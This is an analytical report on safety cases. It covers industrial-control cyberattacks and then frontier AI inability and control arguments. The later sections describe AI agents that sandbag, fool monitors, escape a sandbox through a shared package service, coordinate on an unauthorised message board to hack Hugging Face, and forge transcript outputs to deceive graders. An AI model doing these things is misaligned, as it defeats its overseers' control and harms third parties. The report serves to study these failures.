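| A plant supplying heat to almost 500,000 customers | Only authorised people held powerful accounts on its computers | Security software blocked the destructive program, and heating continued |
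| A smaller plant supplying heat to about 50,000 residents | A private mobile data network carried only legitimate traffic | A steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped for a short time, and heating continued |

Many of the devices at the farms still had their factory passwords. At two sites, the attacker also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. Disabling a relay doesn't cause a fault, but the relay can no longer isolate one. The relays would have been harder to attack if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations and disabled the account the attacker used. As with the key at Petro Rabigh, a safety property depended on a setting that made no difference in ordinary operation.

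According to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*, the attacker had enough access to interrupt generation at the farms, but losing all 30 would not have made the Polish grid unstable at the time. This is more useful reassurance than the absence of a blackout, because it doesn't depend on what the attacker chose to do.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* first made the attack on the smaller heating plant public in August 2026. Contractors were doing maintenance on the day of the attack, and the plant's operators initially assumed the contractors had made a mistake. The operators reported the stoppage for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew about the other attacks. A similar stoppage on a day without other attacks might have been blamed on human error, just as Petro Rabigh's June shutdown was blamed on a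 mechanical fault.

The attacker had come from one of the wind farms. The wind farm and the heating plant both used a private mobile network managed by the grid operator. The network was meant to connect each site to the operator, but it also let any device on it contact any other. A safety analyst at the heating plant would have had little reason to consider a wind farm's security. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and believes it is widespread elsewhere. It now advises plants that can't check how such a network is set up to trust it no more than the internet.

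CERT Polska linked the attacker's infrastructure to a group known by several names, including Static Tundra and Dragonfly. US prosecutors have alleged that Dragonfly is a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB. The group had long shown an interest in energy companies, but this was the first destructive attack publicly attributed to it. Anyone who based a safety case on the group's record would have assumed that it only spied.

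### What IEC 61511 and IEC 62443 require

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for safety systems in process plants. Its second edition, published in 2016, added a requirement to assess security risks to the safety system. The assessment must describe the threats, including deliberate attacks, their likelihood and possible consequences, and determine what further protection the plant needs. The design must withstand the risks identified in the assessment.

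This requirement makes it much harder for a plant to leave attackers out of its safety argument altogether. But the plant still has to estimate how likely an attack is, usually with almost no relevant data, and decide which attackers to consider. Triton came a year after the new edition, so publishing the requirement was clearly not enough. We can't tell from either case how well a plant that had followed it would have done.

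IEC 62443, a series of standards on the security of industrial control systems, describes the attackers more explicitly. It has four security levels:

| Security level | What the system should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attack by simple means, with few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with moderate resources, specialised skills and moderate motivation |
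| 4 | Deliberate attack by sophisticated means, with extensive resources, specialised skills and high motivation |

Security levels look like safety integrity levels, but security level 3 describes an opponent rather than a range of failure probabilities. Engineers therefore can't multiply security levels together as they might multiply probabilities, and words like "moderate" leave plenty of room for argument. Still, a reviewer can ask whether level 2 is enough for a refinery that a foreign government might want to damage.

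The standard also distinguishes between the security level a plant needs, the level a product can provide when properly configured, and the level the plant has achieved. Much of what went wrong in Saudi Arabia and Poland was a gap between the last two. The Triconex had a key switch that could have blocked the malware, and the Polish devices had passwords that somebody could have changed. ICS-CERT notes that a newer Triconex controller complies with IEC 62443, which is good evidence about the product but not about how a plant has set the key switch.

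Under IEC 62443, plants should also keep safety equipment in a separate network zone. If they can't, they must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related. A plant that shares a network to save money must therefore protect its ordinary control system to the same standard as its safety system, which may offset some of the saving.

### Adding security to the case for a nuclear smart device

In 2017, Bloomfield and colleagues examined how security would change the safety assessment of a "smart device" in a nuclear plant. A smart device is an instrument or component with a built-in microprocessor that its user can't reprogram, such as a radiation monitor or a turbine governor. They found, as in their earlier work on an outline safety case, that writers often leave their assumptions about attackers unstated.

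This time they offered a way to state them, a scale of five capability levels. Level A is somebody without access to the system, who may use programs written by others. Level B covers people with physical access but no special training, including an employee who unknowingly uses a compromised machine. Somebody at level C has a basic understanding of security and uses standard tools. An expert at level D can customise tools and obtain equipment to practise on. Level E adds the ability to build new tools and large test facilities, coordinate several attacks and influence expert insiders.

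The assessor asks which level an attacker would need to cause a particular failure. Triton probably required level E, or at least D. Once on the network, someone at level C could probably have damaged a Polish device that still had its factory password. Those who did so were far more capable, but the safety case should record the lowest level that would suffice. Bloomfield and colleagues expected government agencies to advise on which attackers a plant should plan for, because device manufacturers have no access to intelligence reports.

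They also added claims about secrecy, which safety cases rarely contain. A device should not leak information that makes an attack easier, and parts of the safety assessment should also stay secret, because knowing how assessors tested a device can help an attacker. The Triton attackers apparently valued this kind of information. According to the FBI, they broke back into a file server after the August shutdown to learn how the plant had responded. But secrecy also prevents outside reviewers from finding hidden assumptions in documents they aren't allowed to read.

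Several of the proposals address the risk that the delivered device differs from the one the assessors tested. A plant could buy anonymously, so that the supplier doesn't know which units are going to a nuclear site. Assessors could test the delivered units instead of a typical sample, though this would require a cheaper way of repeating the tests.

Bloomfield and colleagues say one of the most significant effects of considering security is having to account for threats to the independence of safety barriers. They think an attack could more plausibly defeat several layers of defence than accidents could, so they want more emphasis on recovery. The smaller Polish heating plant supports this. Its layers failed, but its operators reloaded the controllers from backups and kept the outage short. However, the 2017 paper only lists what would have to change and doesn't apply the changes to an actual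 device, so it can't show how much they would cost or how many weaknesses they would catch.

### Whether security can make a plant less safe

Safety engineers have good reason to be wary of some of these repairs. Many safety controllers have built-in accounts that the plant can't remove. Dragos describes these accounts as poor security but vital for getting control of the device in an emergency. Newer Triconex controllers don't have them and require both ends of a connection to prove their identity. That keeps out intruders, but during a fire it could also lock out an engineer whose credentials have expired.

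At the Polish heating plant, the attacker stopped the controllers and then protected them with a password, so the operators couldn't simply restart them. They had to restore the factory settings and load their backups, which also erased the controllers' logs. A controller that nobody on site could reset would be more secure against a saboteur in the building, but it would have prolonged this outage.

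Software updates are also risky, as they were for pacemakers, and the plant's existing safety evidence is about the old version. Bloomfield and colleagues note that justifying safety may be too slow to keep up with security problems. They suggest updating in stages and using different types of device where possible, so that one bad update or newly discovered weakness doesn't affect everything at once.

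They accept that "increased security may reduce safety" in some circumstances, and propose setting the rules for security and safety together, according to the conditions at the time. When the threat from attackers is high and the plant is running normally, security can take priority, provided that somebody has shown the restrictions to be acceptably safe. In a safety emergency with little sign of an attack, the plant may relax its security and deal with the threats in some other way. When the threat and the emergency are both serious, they call the situation "very uncertain" and suggest that staff may need a manual way to override the security policy. An attacker would want to trigger that override, so the safety case would have to cover it too.

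The objection is convincing for measures that could delay someone trying to make the plant safe, such as a password on an emergency control. It is much weaker for measures that only delay reprogramming, which engineers rarely need to do in a hurry. With the key at Petro Rabigh turned to "run", the controllers and the operators could still have shut the plant down. An engineer who wanted to change the program would have had to fetch the key first, so the plant would have needed a rule about who keeps it.

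## Inability arguments: whether tests show the most a model can do

AI developers have often been able to simply argue that their model isn't capable of causing a given harm and would therefore be safe even without safeguards. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues noted in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) that developers at the time relied mainly on these inability arguments. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one in which the developer lists "red lines", capabilities the model must not have, and presents evidence that the model hasn't crossed them.

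The evidence usually comes from tests, and the reasoning goes like this:

can cause the harm → has the capability → passes the tests

If the model fails the tests, it can't cause the harm. The logic is valid, but it depends on five premises.

| Premise | Who could make it false |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the capability | A user who supplies what the model lacks, or a model that finds another way |
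| The test tasks are no harder than the harm | A developer who picks tasks its model is bad at, or a user who does the hardest part |
| Elicitation came close to the model's best | A user or thief who gets more out of the model than the testers did |
| The model tried | The model, or a data poisoner who taught it to do badly in tests |
| The model in use is the one tested | A user who adds tools, or a thief or data poisoner who changes the model with further training |

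Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test. A data poisoner plants material in a model's training data to change how the model behaves.

Small doubts about the premises add up. If a reviewer is 90% sure of each of the five premises and the doubts are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the doubts aren't independent, the chance could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

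### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5

The best-documented public example is Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case about scheming, which means knowingly and covertly pursuing a goal the developer didn't intend. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, by Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, argues that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need stealth that matches the top 5% of people and basic situational awareness, which means understanding its own circumstances well enough to make use of them. A model that lacks either capability is safe, according to the argument.

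The tests covered seven models, including three versions of Gemini 2.5. Each stealth test gave the model an official task, a secret task and some form of oversight to evade. The testers told the models to be stealthy because the aim was to measure ability rather than inclination.

| Secret task | People in the human comparison | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Make a user miss a meeting and hide the evidence | 5 | None |
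| Get a person to hire the weaker applicant | 34 | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro |
| Break customer-support rules despite spot checks | 5 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
| Get forbidden information past a monitor that reads every email | 18 | None |
| Get it past a monitor that reads only some emails | 7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

To pass, a model had to do better than the top half of the people who tried the task. The testers had too few people to measure the top 5%. No model passed more than two of the five tests.

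In each of the eleven awareness tests, a model worked on a simulated user's computer, where something it didn't know about prevented it from finishing its task. In one test, the model needed a database, but a settings file had disabled the database tool. A model passed a test if it succeeded in more than 20% of its attempts. The best model passed three tests, and on four others, no model succeeded in any attempt.

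DeepMind's researchers treat the safety case as valid as long as a model passes fewer than nine awareness tests or fewer than four stealth tests. They call the numbers "inevitably somewhat arbitrary", but the scores of two and three were well short of both limits. The "or" is more worrying, because a model that passed all five stealth tests and eight awareness tests would still count as safe.

### Harm without the missing capability

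A model that lacks awareness can still get the relevant information from somebody else. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that the information may be in the text the model receives with its task. When DeepMind's testers told the models about the relevant settings, the models' success rate rose sharply. Phuong and colleagues took this as confirmation that the models had lacked awareness rather than the ability to act on it. But it also means that a helpful colleague or a well-written instruction file could make up for the missing awareness.

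The reviewers describe three scenarios that start with an employee's mistake. Stealth and awareness would help the model in all three, but neither is necessary. In one, an engineer gives a coding agent access to systems close to live services. The agent changes some settings, and a colleague approves the change without seeing the danger, causing a widespread outage. The reviewers thought all three scenarios were moderately plausible without further safeguards.

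An attacker can also do the scheming for the model. Balesni and colleagues note that a person or another AI system could train a model to carry out a plan that it could never have devised. A test of whether the model can scheme would then correctly show that it can't, but wouldn't show whether it can carry out someone else's plan.

The best support for this premise is an analysis that starts with the harm and works back to the capabilities it requires, much as Weinstock and Goodenough recommended for infusion pumps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) does this for hacking. It describes each danger as an attacker, a method and a target. In its main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as effectively as a junior professional could. The developer tests the easiest dangers first,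 because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.

That is sensible, but it assumes that tasks that are easy for people are also easy for models. A model might fail at something a junior professional does every day and succeed at something an expert finds hard, so the developer should also test some of the dangerous tasks that people find harder.

Attacks that nobody has thought of are a bigger problem, because there is nothing to test. For these, the template relies on the developer watching for new kinds of attack and taking the model offline if necessary. Those are safeguards, so this branch is a control argument. Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for it. The harm could happen before anyone responds, and developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

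### Eleven tests that may count as three

DeepMind made its tests fairly easy so that failing them would be evidence that a model can't cause the harm in question. This is the right approach for an inability argument, because a model that fails a test harder than causing the harm may still be able to cause it.

The reviewers found that nine of the eleven awareness tests are variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish without changing a settings file. They therefore count the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model that never thought of editing a settings file would pass at most two of the eleven, so it would always stay below the limit of nine, however well it understood its situation in other ways.

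A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to awareness, such as stopping too soon or using its tools badly. The test is then harder than it looks, because it requires several abilities at once.

The human comparisons are weak too. Only five people took the customer-support test, and they scored unexpectedly low. Phuong and colleagues suspect that people took the long, complicated task less seriously than the models did. A low human score is the safer error, because a model can then pass more easily and be counted as dangerous. But with so few people, chance could easily make a human score too high instead.

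For each result, the reviewers asked whether it was more likely if DeepMind's claim was true than if it was false. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at the kinds of task tested, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in use. They considered these judgements too subjective to put numbers on.

Goemans and colleagues suggest testing people of known skill on the same tasks, so that a model's score can be related to real-world ability. They also want outsiders to check the choice of tasks, because a developer keen to release a model may favour tasks the model fails. Even good tasks may miss some dangerous capabilities, and Balesni and colleagues say there is no agreed way to show that a list of such capabilities is complete.

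### Worst-case fine-tuning

A test score shows what the testers got a model to do, and somebody else may get it to do more. DeepMind's testers looked for the best prompts for Gemini and reused them for the other companies' models, so they were less confident in the results for those models. They didn't train any of the models to do better.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's abilities depends on the attacker. According to Goemans and colleagues, modest effort may be enough if the danger comes from unskilled users. For skilled attackers, testers should give the model tools, write software to help it through long tasks, and train it on relevant examples, until further work brings little improvement. Even then, a government might have better training data, such as a private collection of software flaws. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the danger threshold low enough to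 leave a margin for this.

OpenAI went further in 2025 with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, so attackers don't need to steal it and OpenAI can't take it back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company took the role of an attacker before the release. The researchers assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests and to get better at biology and hacking.

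The training removed almost all of the refusals and had little effect on the model's general ability. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model had scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the human expert benchmark of about 20%. An inability argument based on the released model's zero would have been wrong, because the model was unwilling to answer rather than unable.

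The retrained model was still less capable on average than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged below its "High" danger threshold. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained model also remained worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

In hacking, the extra training made little difference. Every model tested, including o3, scored zero on simulated networks unless it received hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field.

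This is much better evidence than a test of the released model, and it comes with a description of the attacker that a reader can dispute. Wallace and colleagues also list reasons they may have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't add back the biology material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

The hacking result looks especially fragile. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Better software around the model might fix some of these, and Wallace and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance. The 2025 weights are still available to anyone who has since found a better method.

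OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other downloadable models and concluded that releasing it would add little to the existing risk. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on such comparisons alone. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of releases could cross the High threshold without any one of them standing out.

### Sandbagging and evaluation awareness

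The discussion so far has assumed that the model does its best. A model may instead sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming in a test, and this can make a failed test almost useless as evidence of inability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers think a model has a 20% chance of having a dangerous capability. A model without it always fails their test, and a model with it fails one time in ten if it tries. When the model fails, the chance that it has the capability drops from 20% to about 2%. Now suppose that half of all capable models would always fail on purpose. The same result then lowers the chance only to about 12%, and fifty failures in a row would lower it only to about 11%, so repeating the test is almost useless. Repeating laboratory tests on Volkswagen's diesel cars would have been uninformative for the same reason, because their software detected the tests and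 reduced emissions during them.

Opinions on the likelihood of sandbagging have changed quickly. In November 2024, Goemans and colleagues called it hypothetical and thought the leading models very unlikely to be capable of it. But Balesni and colleagues were already citing research in which AI agents had strategically pretended to be less capable. A model that recognises a test can behave differently in it, though the experiments on evaluation awareness in the International AI Safety Report 2026 don't show that models will sandbag.

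The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 did the opposite and went to extraordinary lengths to get the answers to a test. For an inability argument, this kind of cheating errs on the safe side, because it makes a model look more capable than it is. But the same models might not try as hard on a test where a high score could lead their developer to restrict them.

People, not just the model itself, could cause a model to underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities. Balesni and colleagues note that a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and might have a commercial reason to. Someone who poisons the training data could in principle do the same without the developer's knowledge.

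Balesni and colleagues give three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging:

- **It can't.** The developer shows that the model lacks the reasoning ability that sandbagging requires.
- **Somebody would notice.** The developer monitors the model's reasoning during the test for signs of an intention to fail. This works only if the model reasons where a monitor can read it. If it could do all of this reasoning inside its network, Balesni and colleagues thought that monitoring would be impossible with the methods of 2024.
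- **Training would prevent it.** The developer trains the model on good solutions to very similar tasks, after which it should find it hard to act as if it couldn't do them.

Training is the most practical of these, but it also has gaps. The example solutions must come from something at least as capable as the model, and they must suit the model's strengths. In one case the paper describes, a model may be best at solving physics problems by running simulations, so training it only on algebraic solutions could hide its real ability. Training by reward, as OpenAI used on gpt-oss, avoids this problem, but it can only reinforce things the model does at least occasionally, so it wouldn't work on a model that never tried.

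Developers can also test a series of models of increasing size and look for one that does worse than the trend predicts. That would expose a model that sandbags clumsily, but probably not one that fails just often enough to stay on the trend.

Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that DeepMind's testers took no measures against sandbagging. This matters most for the awareness tests, because a model has to understand something about its situation to see any advantage in failing, so the models most able to fake a failure are the ones the tests are supposed to catch. Arguing that the model can't sandbag doesn't help here, since that would assume what the tests are meant to establish. Sandbagging could also defeat the stealth branch and the awareness branch together.

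Gemini 2.5 was probably not sandbagging. It succeeded more often when the testers explained the settings, and a model failing on purpose would be unlikely to improve. This evidence is indirect, and DeepMind's safety case doesn't use it to rule out sandbagging.

### The model with its tools, memory and updates

The reviewers described an AI system in use as having eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory, its tools, the monitors and the people who review its work. By their account, DeepMind tested only one, the language model. That is a little harsh, because the tests did provide simulated email and file tools. But most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, so they couldn't show what a model might learn about its situation over weeks of work with a permanent memory.

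This premise can fail without an attacker. An ordinary customer who connects the model to company files may give it information and access that it lacked in the test. The reviewers also suggest that a system could divide a harmful plan into steps that each look innocent, so the model would need less stealth than the test designers assumed.

DeepMind's case also covers the "immediate successors" of the models tested, but its own results suggest that extending it to them is risky. On the test in which the model has to make a user miss a meeting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 18 out of 100, while Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the same generation that spends longer reasoning, scored 65. The top humans averaged 76. Deep Think still failed, but it closed most of the gap between Pro and the top humans on a test that the reviewers considered among the most informative of the five.

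Developers are also working to improve some of the abilities that the argument assumes the model lacks. For example, an assistant is more useful to customers if it understands its own settings and limits. A developer can support the assumption that the model lacks them by testing the complete system and limiting the claim to the exact version and permissions tested.

### Why a later paper would drop the inability branch

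In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tried to reuse DeepMind's argument. Some of its researchers had also worked on the review. Its example is a fictional company, RobotCorp, that makes robots that share workplaces with people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write some of its code. In most safety-critical industries, RobotCorp could build on the supplier's safety case.

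DeepMind's case was a poor fit for RobotCorp. It covers only "severe harm", and the reviewers' threshold for severe harm was far above RobotCorp's threshold of $10 million in losses or a single death. The case also assumes that people will oversee the model about as closely as they oversee employees. DeepMind may be able to promise this in its own offices, but customers who buy the model don't get that oversight. The paper concludes that DeepMind's inability case was arguably a control case.

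The paper lists 18 defeaters for RobotCorp's safety case. Eleven concern the inherited inability branch, and all eleven are unresolved. Here are those eleven, sorted by the premise they attack.

| Premise | Defeaters |
|---|---|
| The harm requires the capability | Harm can happen without stealth; the model may use strategies no human would; it may have non-human abilities that get past oversight; it could try settings at random without understanding them; nobody has defined "basic situational awareness" precisely |
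| The tests are no harder than the harm | The stealth tests are unrealistic and also measure other abilities; the awareness tests are narrow; the human comparisons are noisy; both branches rely on the same kind of test |
| The model tried | A model that recognises a test could change its behaviour |
| The model in use is the one tested | Tools, memory and accumulated information might add stealth |

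The paper rates three of these as high in severity: the use of tests that are all of the same kind, the model's ability to recognise a test, and the effect of tools and memory. It describes "a strong case for removing" the inability branch. The draft keeps the branch as a source of extra confidence, but notes that this is inconsistent with calling the argument flawed elsewhere.

Dropping the inability branch seems right for RobotCorp. With eleven open defeaters, the branch adds little confidence, and keeping it might persuade a busy manager that the company has one more layer of protection than it does. But RobotCorp is fictional, and the evidence for its replacement safeguards is still marked as "to be gathered". The paper makes a good case that the inability branch is weak, but it doesn't show that the replacement safeguards are any stronger.

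### Where inability claims still work

Some inability claims need hardly any testing. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that can't process audio because its designers built it only for text. Neither the model nor a user could change that by trying harder. Claims that a model can't do something because it lacks access are less secure. A model without an internet connection can't send an email, but a sufficiently capable one might find a way to connect.

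Inability claims can also work for weaker models when the margin is large. If a small model fails easy tasks even after determined retraining by skilled people, it probably can't do much harder ones. Such a model would suit a company like RobotCorp, which could rely on the claim without copying the developer's oversight. However, Wallace and colleagues expected the margin to shrink, and warned that if progress continued, even small downloadable models might reach the High threshold.

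Some inability claims no longer hold for the most capable models. OpenAI gave up the claim for biology in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT Agent as High capability in that field. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that the best models still struggled to carry out complex hacking operations from start to finish. After the Hugging Face break-in less than a year later, nobody could credibly argue that the models involved were unable to do serious damage by hacking.

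The August 2026 paper cites that incident as a reason to expect that inability arguments will "likely no longer be viable" for the most capable systems. The prediction probably holds for any broad claim that a leading model couldn't cause severe harm. But the incident involved OpenAI's models, so it doesn't contradict DeepMind's conclusion about Gemini 2.5, nor does it show that OpenAI's models could cause every other kind of harm. A developer might still defend a narrow claim about one harm with tests designed for it.

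Developers still need the tests after they give up the inability claim. A high score is much more reliable evidence than a low one, because a model can't pretend to have a skill it lacks, although it can sometimes cheat. Developers should rely less on low scores, especially when deciding how closely to watch a model. If they underestimate a model, they may leave it unmonitored, which is a problem for the control arguments in the next section.

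## Control arguments: whether safeguards hold against the model

If a developer can no longer show that its model is unable to cause harm, it can turn to a control argument, which relies on safeguards such as barriers around the model, a monitor that checks its actions, and staff who can shut it down. The argument assumes that the model will attack, so the developer doesn't have to judge the model's intentions. But the argument still depends on what the model can't do, because the developer has to show that the model couldn't get past the safeguards if it tried.

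### The three claims

The UK's AI Security Institute has published an outline of such an argument. In *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, Korbak, Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) working inside an AI company. The developer wants to show that the agent won't leak sensitive information. A red team deliberately builds models that try to leak data, and runs them in a stand-in for the real workplace. The safety case then depends on three claims:

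1. The red team drew out the model's real ability to leak data.
2. The safeguards work at least as well in use as they did in the test.
3. The developer is conservative when it uses the test results to estimate how likely a leak is in use.

The first claim is about elicitation, so it can fail in most of the ways that inability arguments fail. The third is easier to judge with invented numbers. Suppose the red team's models make 3,000 attempts to leak data and the safeguards catch every one. By the 3/n rule, the testers can say with 95% confidence that attempts like these succeed less than 0.1% of the time. If the real agent carried out a million tasks a year and tried to leak data in every one, that bound would still allow 1,000 leaks a year. The developer could reply that the agent will rarely try, but that reply relies on the agent's good behaviour, which a control argument is not supposed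 to assume.

The expected number of leaks falls from 1,000 to about 0.001 if the developer withdraws the agent the first time the safeguards catch it. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of leaks before the first catch is p/(1 − p). The entire millionfold reduction comes from assuming that somebody will act on the first warning.

The second claim holds only if the barriers are as strong in use as in the test, and the monitor is switched on and reading accurate records. If the red team tested one agent at a time, the agents in use also have to act separately.

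### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, despite the companies' safeguards. It sorts the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

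According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating what an opponent would do.

The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to make it look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

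To study opportunity, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Models need notes too, because on hard problems they have to reason in writing, in a chain of thought that a monitor can read. METR therefore thought that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This is reassuring only if a monitor reads the chain of thought and isn't fooled by it.

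METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then left. The companies could also redact non-public information about themselves. METR acknowledges that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions.

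### The escape in July 2026

Four months later, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone in an isolated environment.

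No control safety case for these tests appears to be public, so the incident isn't an example of a model defeating one. But the tests relied on assumptions that a control safety case for such agents would also need. The first was containment. The agents had no direct internet connection, but they needed software packages, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared internal service that supplied them. Containment therefore depended on the assumption that the agents couldn't get out through this service, which turned out to be false.

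Agents reached the public internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

Agents also compromised OpenAI's own research systems. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the package service, using material that earlier agents had left there. They benefited from an earlier break-in, so they did not start from the clean environment that a developer might assume for each new test.

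OpenAI has since concluded that no single control should be "assumed to be fully robust", and that controls must be independent of one another. Chemical engineers have said the same for decades. Independence is harder to achieve when the agents can search for whatever the controls have in common.

### Cooperation between separate runs

The agents were also supposed to be isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

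Some agents took charge, and METR estimates that one of them sent about 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments to help the group, even though doing so would probably make them fail their own tasks. Together, the agents reached several milestones that METR thinks a single agent of similar ability would probably not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

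A calculation shows why cooperation between agents matters so much to a safety case. Suppose that causing some harm takes three separate discoveries, and that any one agent has a 1% chance of making each of them. A red team that tests agents one at a time will find that an agent makes all three about one time in a million. With 1,000 agents working separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is only about 0.1%. But if they share what they find, the group needs only one agent to make each discovery, and its chance of getting all three is over 99.9%.

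Real agents interfere with one another, and METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The calculation still shows that a red team could test single agents correctly and be wrong about the group by a factor of about a thousand.

Messages from other agents also changed what an agent was willing to do. METR looked at 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical but thought it would help the group. At least one agent refused and called the plan malicious, in a passage that readers quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

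OpenAI had partly taught its models to communicate through unauthorised channels. It trains them to cooperate through an official tool, and in rare cases during training they had learned to improvise other channels when the tool was off. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication hardly changed, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

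### A research model that nobody was monitoring closely

OpenAI's network security tools raised alarms. The company also monitored chains of thought, but it concentrated on coding agents that staff were using rather than on research tests. The implicit assumption was that a model no customer would use, running in a sealed test, didn't need the same attention.

Switching off other safeguards, including the filters that block dangerous hacking, made sense because leaving them on could make a model look less capable than it is, as with gpt-oss's refusals. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the same practice and adds that it is safe only if the test is properly contained. A test meant to support an inability argument therefore needs its own control argument, even though most of the controls are off during the test.

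OpenAI has examined whether its usual safeguards would have helped. In its experiments, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

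These results are encouraging, but OpenAI got them after it knew what to look for. A hundredfold reduction may also offer less protection than it suggests when tens of thousands of agents are running and one of them can start a message board for the rest. An alert to the security team would have helped only if the team had stopped the test, which it had declined to do after an earlier alert in June.

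In October 2026, METR reported that a trial exercise to stress-test OpenAI's internal monitoring system had uncovered several new vulnerabilities (Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026). Anthropic has had gaps too. The blog post *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists a case from the company's August report in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

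### False outputs in the transcripts

Anyone monitoring or later investigating an agent depends on its transcript, which records what the agent wrote, the commands it ran and their outputs. METR studied about 1,300 transcripts from the incident and found that at least 96 of them, or over 7%, contained false outputs that agents had deliberately produced. One transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" where the command should have printed "REAL".

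All the false outputs METR found were small tests like this and easy to spot. The agents' reasoning shows that they were trying to fool the automated scorer, which they expected to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. They spent days on this, although OpenAI had never set up such a check.

OpenAI reports that the models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR found the false outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. Both findings could be true if graders and monitors use a different record. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking the report's claims was outside the investigation's scope.

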